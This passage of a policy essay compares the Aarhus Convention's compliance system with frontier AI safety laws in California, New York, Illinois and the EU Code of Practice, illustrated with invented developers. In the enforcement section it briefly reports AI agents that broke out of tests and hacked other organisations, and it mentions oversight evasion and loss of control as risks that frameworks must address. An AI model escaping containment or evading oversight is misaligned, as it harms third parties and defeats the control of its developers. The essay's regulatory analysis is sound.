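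Requests to the Commission rose from 48 in the whole period before the amendment to 69 between December 2021 and July 2025. None of the earlier requests had led the Commission to revise or withdraw a measure, and *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* predicts that the impact will remain limited. The institution that made a decision still reviews it, and a court that finds fault can annul only the institution's reply, leaving the original measure in place.

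A second dispute followed a similar course. In 2015 the Committee received a complaint that environmental groups could not challenge the Commission's state aid decisions, in this case on aid for the Hinkley Point nuclear plant in England. The Committee found a breach in March 2021, but the EU got endorsement of that finding postponed to 2025. In May 2025 the Commission changed its state aid rules to allow some reviews.

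The Court of Justice has used the Convention selectively. In a 2011 case about Slovakia's brown bears, it held that Article 9(3) was too imprecise for individuals to rely on directly, but told national courts to interpret their own rules, as far as possible, so that environmental groups could sue. In 2022 it required Germany to let an environmental group challenge the approval of cars that might contain illegal emissions devices. These rulings come close to the Committee's view of Article 9(3), but the court did not cite the Committee. It has also refused to similarly relax the test for access to the EU's own courts. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* suggests that the judges avoid citing the Committee because they would then face pressure to meet the same standard. This is plausible but hard to prove, since judges seldom explain why they left out a citation.

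### Resistance since 2025

The parties met again in Geneva in November 2025. A month earlier, the Committee had published a finding against the UK in a case begun in 2017. The *Briefing* from Friends of the Earth, which brought the complaint, describes the problem as the lack of a consistent framework for public input on draft laws that may significantly affect the environment. The finding could have greatly strengthened one of the treaty's weakest duties, to "strive to promote" participation in lawmaking.

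The UK refused to endorse it. Day's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* reports that on the morning of the meeting, the government said it would not endorse findings on the long-running costs complaint either. It also proposed that the findings against every country wait until the next Meeting, four years later. The Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) records a narrower EU proposal to postpone only the most recent findings to an extraordinary session in 2026, because governments had not had time to assess them.

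Governments were right that a month is short for a complicated finding, but Barritt and Leino-Sandberg note that the same timetable had applied at the previous six meetings. Eleanor Sharpston, a Committee member and former Advocate General, told the governments that "you change the rules for the future, you do not retrofit them". The Meeting postponed only the UK decision. ELF's *Standoff in Geneva threatens Access to Environmental Justice* warns that action on British costs could now wait until after the 2029 Meeting.

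The Committee's independence and funding also came under pressure. The Commission nominated a member of its own legal service to the Committee, but accepted a compromise candidate after the Committee's chair, Norway and Switzerland objected. The parties kept contributions to the Convention's budget voluntary, as the EU had proposed, although the secretariat had only about $20,000 available for 2026. Martins's *Aarhus Convention* (2026), a campaigner's account, says governments are letting the treaty decline by quietly withholding money.

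The UK is also narrowing legal challenges at home. *The real problem with JR* (Dumitriu, 2026) supports the change. It cites an estimate by National Highways, the state company that runs England's main roads, that the delay from a legal challenge to a major road scheme costs taxpayers £60–120 million on average, mostly from paying idle workers and from rising prices for materials. National Highways has an interest in facing fewer challenges, and the estimate does not show how many were justified, but the sums are large enough to explain why ministers want reform.

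Judges can already end weak challenges sooner under the Planning and Infrastructure Act, as one did in 2026 with a case against a solar farm in Kent. In May 2026 the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, proposed changing the period for bringing challenges and letting ministers, with Parliament's approval, give the most important energy projects the same legal weight as an Act of Parliament. The second proposal might take some decisions outside the Convention, which exempts bodies acting in a legislative capacity. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Infrastructure Judicial Review Overhaul Risks Legal Delays* warn that the plans could cause more delay. The government also plans to revise the costs rules by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets 2027 Deadline for Environmental Legal-Cost Rule Changes*, though the government's published documents do not show a broader plan to remove the protections.

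### What made the terms firmer

Members of the public started both the costs dispute and the dispute over the EU's courts. Governments hardly ever complain about one another. They made only three submissions in about fifteen years, and those alone would have given the Committee few occasions to interpret the Convention. Without published reasons, a ruling that £39,454 was too much would have helped hardly anyone but the Belfast residents' association, whereas the principles behind it could apply to a nuisance claim or a Danish appeal fee.

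Court enforcement seems to have made the biggest difference to how quickly the UK and the EU changed their rules. The UK government introduced the cost caps within five years of the complaints, when the Commission was already suing it. No higher court could make the Court of Justice change its own test, and the EU took thirteen years to amend the Regulation. Since the UK left the EU, the Commission can no longer sue it over costs, and the UK government has become much more willing to reject the Committee's findings. Two disputes are not enough to prove the point, and the nuisance gap remained even while the UK was an EU member. But the Committee evidently depends on goodwill when no court can force compliance. A similar process under the AI laws would depend on who may challenge a developer and whether the regulator or court that decides the case publishes its reasons.

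Even where all these conditions held, they only made the procedures more precise. With a £5,000 cap, the pig farm's neighbour knows what she risks by going to court, but the cap does not limit the farm's ammonia emissions. When complainants in a case about Ukraine alleged a breach of Article 1, on the right to an adequate environment, the Committee replied in 2005 only that breaching the Convention's operative provisions is inconsistent with its objective, and did not define "adequate". A court could likewise settle what a "material" risk of catastrophe means in California's law without setting any limit on that risk.

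## The duty to write and publish a safety framework

Under the Aarhus Convention, governments need only "encourage" companies to tell the public about their environmental impact. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a safety framework, put it into practice, comply with it and publish it "clearly and conspicuously" (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. That wording requires a company to have an approach to each subject and disclose it, but mostly lets the company choose the approach.

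### The ten subjects

A company might have a new model that could help a novice make a pathogen. Its framework must explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The section doesn't name any standard, so the company could adopt a published one in full, or it could write that its staff review the main ones every year and use what fits.

The framework must also cover risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a company adds safeguards or stops. The company must describe how it defines the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses a model against them. The phrase "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" implies that some thresholds must exist, but not that they must be measurable, so "a significant increase in a novice's ability" would probably comply.

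Two of the subjects concern mitigations, or safeguards that reduce a risk. The company describes how it applies them in light of its threshold assessments, and how it reviews their adequacy when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively in-house. The company itself judges adequacy, which makes the standard less demanding than it would be if someone else did. A company that finds its safeguards barely good enough and releases the model has still carried out the review it described.

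The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess the risks and test the safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three state laws, calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A company could arguably comply by writing that it relies on its own staff. California may tighten this requirement. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a LessWrong post, lists one bill that creates a voluntary tier of state-credentialed auditors and another that sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. An executive order of 18 September 2026 gave state agencies until 16 November to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

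The framework must also describe how the company protects its unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model answers. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters. "Unreleased" presumably includes weights that the public cannot download, even if people can use the model through a website.

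The law lists internal use separately because a company may use a powerful model for months to write code or do research before selling it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of such risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies.

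The remaining subjects are internal governance, the response to critical safety incidents, and updates to the framework. The requirement on updates lets a developer help define what triggers its own duty to disclose. The developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and its framework must describe how it determines when a modification is substantial enough.

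A framework that answered all ten points with "we have no approach" would presumably fail, because New York and Illinois define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and this one would contain no protocols. But there is a very wide range between that and a good framework.

### Where the law fixes the content

The section is much more exact about dates and reports. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

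By the time it releases a new model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report that gives:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It may report that no outside evaluators took part, if that is true.

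This is much like the Convention, under which an authority has one month to answer a letter but can give the public's objections almost any weight. An official can check in a minute whether a report lists the model's languages, but would find it much harder to judge whether three sentences are enough to summarise a pathogen test, because the section sets no minimum. The Convention is firmer on one point, since the pig farm's permit application has to include its expected emissions, while SB 53 requires no comparable estimate of how much danger a model adds.

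A ban on false statements gives the open-ended parts some force. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. A company that chooses a weak test, as the law allows, therefore cannot claim to have run a strong one. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

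Companies may also redact what they publish when "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Some secrecy is sensible, since the exact protocol of a pathogen test could help someone make the pathogen. But unlike the Convention, SB 53 has no public-interest test for redactions. It also has no equivalent of the Convention's rule that commercial confidentiality cannot keep emissions data secret, so a company might try to redact the figure in its own threshold.

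### What New York and Illinois changed

New York and Illinois copied the ten subjects almost word for word. Latham & Watkins advise that a company already complying with the California and New York laws will need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. One document could probably serve all three states. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
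| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| The framework must describe | how the developer "approaches" each subject | "in detail" how it "handles" each subject | how it "approaches" each subject |
| Reports on internal use, if not quarterly | developer sets the schedule | state office must agree the schedule | state agency must agree the schedule |
| Risk summaries at release | any format | any format | machine-readable |
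| Independent audit | none | none | every year |

New York's wording comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", so a framework with only two vague lines about thresholds might comply with California's law but violate New York's. It remains unclear how much detail is enough, and even a detailed framework could be vague about thresholds. For example, it could describe at length which committee considers a test result without saying what result would concern the committee.

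The legislature found that not all developers provide "consistent and sufficient" information and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", but the Act provides no standard form. It does let the new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could plausibly make every developer report its test results in the same units. It probably could not choose the result at which a developer must add safeguards, because the power concerns information. Still, the office could use its rules to clarify the framework duty, somewhat as the Compliance Committee clarified the Convention's open terms. California's framework section gives no agency a similar power.

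Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The developer's risk summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims".

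Qualified auditors may be scarce. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

### Two developers and one test result

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have built models with the same abilities. Each company recruits 80 novices and sets them a dangerous laboratory task, using a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. In each trial, 10 of the 40 novices who can use only a search engine succeed (25%), compared with 16 of the 40 who can also use the model (40%). The success rate is therefore 1.6 times as high with the model.

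Alder promises in its framework to add extra safeguards if this ratio reaches 1.5. Birch's framework sets the threshold at 2, which the model would reach only if half the novices succeeded with its help. Alder therefore delays its model's release and adds a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, while Birch releases its model unchanged.

Both companies have complied with SB 53. Each published a framework describing how it defines its thresholds and applies its mitigations, followed that framework, and truthfully reported the same figure of 1.6 when it released its model. Both would also comply with New York's law if their frameworks were detailed enough, and an Illinois auditor could give both a clean report.

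An attorney general who thought Birch reckless would need another argument, and the best one may be based on the ban on misleading statements. If Birch announced that its model posed no catastrophic risk, the 40% success rate might make the announcement misleading. Birch would reply that it spoke in good faith and had applied a threshold it published in advance, and would probably succeed.

The companies could also have diverged without choosing different thresholds, because a threshold of 1.5 leaves several decisions open:

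- **The comparison group.** If the first 40 novices had been allowed to use an older chatbot, 14 of them might have succeeded, or 35%. The ratio would then be 40 ÷ 35, or about 1.14, and even Alder would not have to act.
- **The unit.** Success rose by 15 percentage points. A company that had set its threshold at 10 points would have to add safeguards, and one that had set it at 20 would not.
- **The uncertainty.** With only 40 people in each group, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.8 to 3.1. If Birch had promised to act whenever the top of the interval passed 2, it would have to add safeguards. If Alder had promised to act only when the bottom passed 1.5, it would not.

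Birch's scientists may have good reasons to think that the laboratory task is only a small part of making a weapon, but under SB 53 they don't have to persuade anyone of this before the release.

Alder could also raise its threshold to 2 just before the release and take up to 30 days to publish the change. The public might then not learn about the new threshold, or the justification for it, until the model had been on sale for weeks.

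Another invented company, Cedar, promises safeguards in its framework if a model gives novices "meaningful uplift". It can wait until it sees its result, 1.6, before deciding whether that is meaningful. Cedar therefore has more freedom than Birch and much less legal risk than Alder, which would break the law if it forgot its filter. Because the law requires companies to follow the frameworks they write, a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise them to promise less or to use vaguer terms.

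### What companies have actually written

If the criticism of Aarhus also applies to the framework duty, companies will read that duty differently. The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI. It scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after a 2024 international summit in Seoul against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard.

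Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and think low scores may be natural in such a young field, so the totals don't show that the companies are a fifth as careful as airlines. The totals are also a poor measure of how much the frameworks differ, since twelve equally vague documents could all have scored 18%.

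Where companies gave definite figures, the figures differed widely. xAI's framework set its limit for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The state laws set a lower threshold for a catastrophe than either company, at just over fifty people killed or seriously injured. Google DeepMind wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm".

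Most companies resembled Cedar more than Alder or Birch. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds, and the researchers give "meaningful uplift" as an example of the language they found. OpenAI was an exception for AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds is met when a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

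The frameworks also varied widely on other subjects in the state laws:

- **Security.** Amazon described its measures over nearly three pages and named particular encryption standards. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".
- **Outside assessment.** Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outsiders to verify their security, and Anthropic had not made its planned audits mandatory.
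- **Governance.** Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a chief risk officer. Most frameworks did not mention one at all.
- **Stopping.** OpenAI promised to halt further development at its most serious level of capability. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The prediction of divergence is about half right. The companies differ, often sharply, in what they describe and how firmly they promise it. But most have published nothing definite enough to compare on what test result would make them act. Their vague wording may conceal differences as large as the one between Alder and Birch, or broad agreement.

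Outside raters also reach different verdicts. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain the gap by their focus on explicit commitments in the frameworks, whereas other raters also count work such as safety research and reports on individual models.

The study is a limited test of the state laws. It scored documents, so a careless company that promises a lot scores higher than a careful one that writes little. It also scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so Alder and Birch would get the same marks for their thresholds if they set them out equally clearly.

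The most important limit is that companies wrote these frameworks as voluntary commitments, mostly before any state required one. The twelve companies are also not the same group that SB 53 covers. Epoch AI estimates that, as of May 2026, only OpenAI and xAI among the twelve had trained a model above California's computing threshold. The scores are best treated as a baseline, and repeating the study on frameworks written for the state laws would be a much better test.

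There is one early hint of what such a study might find. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, the best-scoring company, published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework". The researchers scored Anthropic's older voluntary policy instead, because they considered it more comprehensive. One example can't establish a trend, but it fits the worry that a legal duty encourages companies to commit to less.

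### Whether publication will bring practice together

Supporters of these laws can accept nearly all of this and still think legislators were right. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that it makes sense to begin with mandatory transparency because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement illustrates his point because it measures progress against the pace of 2024. A legislature that had written that threshold into a statute might already need to amend it.

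Supporters of the law could even count Alder and Birch as a success. Without the duty to publish, nobody outside the two companies would know that Birch tolerates a ratio of 1.6 and Alder does not. With both frameworks public, a biologist can argue that a ratio of 2 is too high, a customer can ask Birch why it needs a higher limit than Alder, and a legislator can see which limits companies consider workable.

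Stelling and colleagues make a similar case for public comparison. When one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call it impractical. They calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practice would score 75%, against a median of 20%. A company with no risk officer can appoint one without new research. For risk analysis, which includes the thresholds, the same exercise gives only 39%. Companies cannot copy a good numerical threshold for safeguards if none of them has one.

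The defence is weak because it assumes that companies which watch each other will copy the more careful one. Alder may notice that Birch released its model without extra safeguards, won customers and suffered no penalty. If Alder then raises its threshold to 2, the two frameworks will match and the prediction that they would diverge will be wrong, but the public will be no safer.

OpenAI's framework and the version of Anthropic's policy in the study already let the company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic's policy said that if a rival built dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own contribution to the risk would be small. This reasoning is defensible for a single company, but if every company follows it, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them.

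Published commitments have also weakened. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework, published that August, omitted the thresholds. Outsiders could notice the change because the frameworks were published. SB 53 would now require a company that weakened its published framework in this way to justify the change, but the relevant section doesn't specify what counts as a justification.

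Companies are also easiest to compare when they report the same thing. The pollution registers under the Kyiv Protocol let the pig farm's neighbour compare one farm's ammonia emissions with another's. Safety frameworks have no common unit. A reader can compare Alder with Birch only because both happened to choose the same ratio, and can't compare Cedar with either.

Ziosi and colleagues say California has yet to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to require every developer to publish novices' success rates with and without the model, the size of the study, and what the comparison group could use. Each company would still choose its own threshold, but Cedar would have to publish its figure of 1.6 beside its promise about "meaningful uplift", and readers could judge whether it had kept that promise.

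## The EU rules, where developers define acceptable risk and a regulator can object

Cedar's promise to act on "meaningful uplift" would not satisfy the European Union's Code of Practice, which requires measurable thresholds for the most serious risks. Birch could keep its ratio of 2, but it would have to justify the figure to a regulator that can fine it or take its model off the market. The European rules are still largely process rules. Unlike the American ones, they call for a company to hold back a model if it finds the risk unacceptable, and they give a public authority ways to dispute that finding.

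### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A systemic risk, as defined in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, comes specifically from "high-impact capabilities", significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. Examples are risks to public health, security or fundamental rights.

The developer must test its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). This duty covers risks from developing, releasing and using the model. Article 55 does not specify how far the developer must reduce them.

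The Code of Practice sets out steps for meeting the duty. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would involve. Following the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it is still bound by the duty and, according to *Article 55*, an annotated edition of the provision, must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

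The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Some of the smaller signatories may not have signed that chapter, because the Commission's *General FAQ* makes it optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign, that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

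### The steps before a release

The chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists the steps a company must complete, in order, before it puts a model on the market. Suppose Birch has signed the Code and wants to release the model that helps novices with the pathogen task.

Birch must first look for risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, among others. The chapter lists four risks that it must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Birch therefore has to study the pathogen risk even if it thinks the risk is remote. It then writes scenarios for how each risk might occur.

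Next, Birch analyses each risk. It collects outside information, such as published research and records of past incidents, and runs evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". Its trial with 80 novices would count as one, since the chapter lists studies of human uplift as an example. Birch must then estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. It may express the estimate as a probability distribution or as a label such as "moderate".

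Birch must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must define tiers based on the model's capabilities. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Birch also describes the safeguards that each tier would require, and forecasts when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before the release. It can change its tiers later, but must record how and why. It must also give the new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days.

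In the last step, Birch decides whether the risks are acceptable by applying its criteria with a safety margin, which has to allow for tests that underestimate the model and safeguards that people manage to bypass. It commits to "only proceed" with developing, using or releasing the model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, Birch must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and go through the steps again.

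Birch does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. By the release date, it must send the Office a report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. The report must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If no independent outsider helped evaluate the model, Birch must explain why. Birch can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

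The regulator therefore learns far more than California's attorney general would from a published framework. The public may learn less, since Birch need only publish summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. xAI had already signed the chapter when it dropped the capability thresholds from its published framework in August 2025. Any framework it sends to the AI Office should contain measurable tiers, but outsiders may be unable to check this.

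### Whether "acceptable" is an outcome rule

The chapter forbids a company to release a model with unacceptable risks, but this is not an outcome rule, because the chapter does not state the result a company must achieve. Its glossary defines "appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art", but not "acceptable". It defines acceptance criteria only as the criteria a company uses to decide whether the risks are acceptable.

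Alder and Birch could therefore still reach opposite decisions about the same abilities, as they did under SB 53, but the Code makes Birch's decision harder to defend. Birch's trial was so small that the true ratio could easily be above 2. If Birch used the top of the 95% confidence interval as its safety margin, it would need about 350 novices in each group, instead of 40, for a result of 1.6 to put the whole interval below 2. The Code does not prescribe this margin, but Birch would have to justify a smaller one.

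The decision step seems better read as allowing that a company's criteria for acceptable risk can be wrong, though it could also mean that a risk is acceptable whenever the company has applied its criteria and determined that it is. A company must justify how its criteria *ensure* that the risk is acceptable, which would be circular if "acceptable" meant only that the risk met the criteria. The chapter also calls for every commitment to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office could then tell Birch that the company had followed its framework perfectly and still released a model that was too dangerous, but the Office would have to argue this without a figure from the Act or the Code.

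The requirement for measurable tiers is of limited help because the tiers measure what a model can do, while the final decision concerns the risk that remains after safeguards. If Birch's next model reached a ratio of 2.5, Birch could add a filter, rate the remaining risk "moderate" and call it acceptable. The filter must be "sufficiently robust" against attempts to get around it, but the chapter sets no maximum success rate for those attempts.

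A company's own decision can also reduce its later duties. Once a model has gone through the full process and the AI Office has received the report, the model can, on certain further conditions, serve as a "safe reference model". The AI Office does not have to agree with the report. If Birch's next model is similarly safe or safer, Birch need not give outside evaluators access to it or publish a summary of its report.

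The chapter is much more specific about model theft. A company must protect its model against attackers including those roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. An appendix lists security measures, and a company that departs from them must achieve the same objectives another way. This is fairly close to combining an outcome rule with a technical rule. The drafters could probably be more exact here because security specialists have long experience with human attackers, while nobody has comparable experience with novices using AI to make pathogens.

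Supporters have a good case that the Code improves on companies' earlier practice. The experts who led the drafting call the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", though they are judging their own work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Most of the voluntary frameworks that SaferAI scored were weak on quantitative thresholds, whereas the Code requires measurable tiers, a safety margin and written reasons. The Code also often sets the state of the art as the minimum, so a company cannot keep using a 2025 test once researchers have developed a clearly better one.

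Critics' objection to Aarhus still applies. "Acceptable" has little fixed meaning until a regulator or court interprets it, just as "not prohibitively expensive" had little until judges and the Compliance Committee ruled on particular legal bills. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other organisations. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power.

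Both views can be right. The Code requires a company to justify its risk limit in writing, which the American laws do not, but a poor justification matters only if somebody reads it and objects.

### What the AI Office can do if it disagrees

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

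Suppose the AI Office thinks Birch's threshold of 2 is too high. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request documents and information, stating its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Under *Article 92*, it can then evaluate the model, with the help of independent experts, and request access to the source code. Draft procedural rules would also let it inspect the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

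*Article 93* lets the European Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. It does not mention Article 55. To make Birch reduce the pathogen risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". A separate clause lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", and that clause does not mention an evaluation. Read literally, the Act makes it easier to recall Birch's model than to demand a better filter, although a court would presumably expect strong evidence for a recall too.

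The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% would be €600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

Many disputes may end without a fine. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting measures. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the company's promises binding and close the case. Birch might promise a filter and stricter monitoring, and the public might well be safer. But the Commission could do this without deciding whether a ratio of 2 was acceptable. Alder and Cedar would then learn less from the case than governments can learn from the Compliance Committee's published reasons.

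The AI Office is also clarifying terms outside individual cases. It chairs a taskforce of signatories that aims to make companies apply the Code consistently. It has also reported on a workshop about who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator (the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). Guidance on acceptable levels of risk would be far more contentious.

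A 2026 amendment to the Act did not change the central provisions. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. The Commission's updated text marks no amendments to Article 93, and the annotated edition lists Article 55 as unchanged since the Act's adoption.

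### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson reminded developers that the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

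The most serious inquiry concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of tests in the summer and hacked other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By November, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security.

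People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says it has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December 2026, it had therefore not fined either company or ordered either to change anything.

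Lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on the two incidents, mainly because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research activities. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this argument because it covers risks from a model's development. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would find it hard to enforce the Code's commitment to stop *developing* a model with unacceptable risks. Even if the Commission can act, it could win the case by showing that the companies isolated their tests badly, without examining any company's thresholds.

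The AI Office may also lack the staff to examine them. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 for the safety unit and expected five to fifteen companies to fall under the systemic-risk rules. Each company must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months if the models' abilities have changed. An official might need only an afternoon to check that Birch's tiers are measurable, but showing that a ratio of 2 is too high could require a new trial with hundreds of novices.

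## The duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53 sets no limit on how much a model may help a novice. But if Alder promises in its framework to add safeguards at a ratio of 1.5, California can penalise it for breaking that promise. The duty to comply is probably the strongest part of the state laws, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

The Aarhus Convention has no close counterpart to the duty to follow one's own framework. A government could interpret "reasonable amount" to suit itself, but it could not rewrite the article containing that phrase, and the Compliance Committee could later reject its interpretation. A frontier developer, by contrast, writes its own rule, is the first to interpret it and can replace it at any time.

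### How a promise binds

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to comply with its framework, publish a required document or report a critical safety incident, or if it makes a prohibited false or misleading statement.

Suppose Alder's model scores 1.6 and Alder releases it on 1 March without the promised filter. Alder has then broken its framework, and announcing that it followed the framework would be a separate violation. Alder could have avoided both violations by raising its threshold to 2 in February, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Raising the threshold on 5 March would not excuse the release. Whether Alder broke the law could therefore depend on when it decided to raise the threshold, but that date may appear only in internal records that SB 53 does not require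 the company to keep.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, legislators answered opponents of the bill late in the process by exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith from the ban on false statements. The duty to comply has no such exception. If Alder's staff forgot the filter, the company has still broken its framework, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

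### Why a vague promise is safer

Alder's lawyers might consider three ways of wording the promise. The table shows what the attorney general would have to prove under each wording if the model scored 1.6 and Alder released it unchanged.

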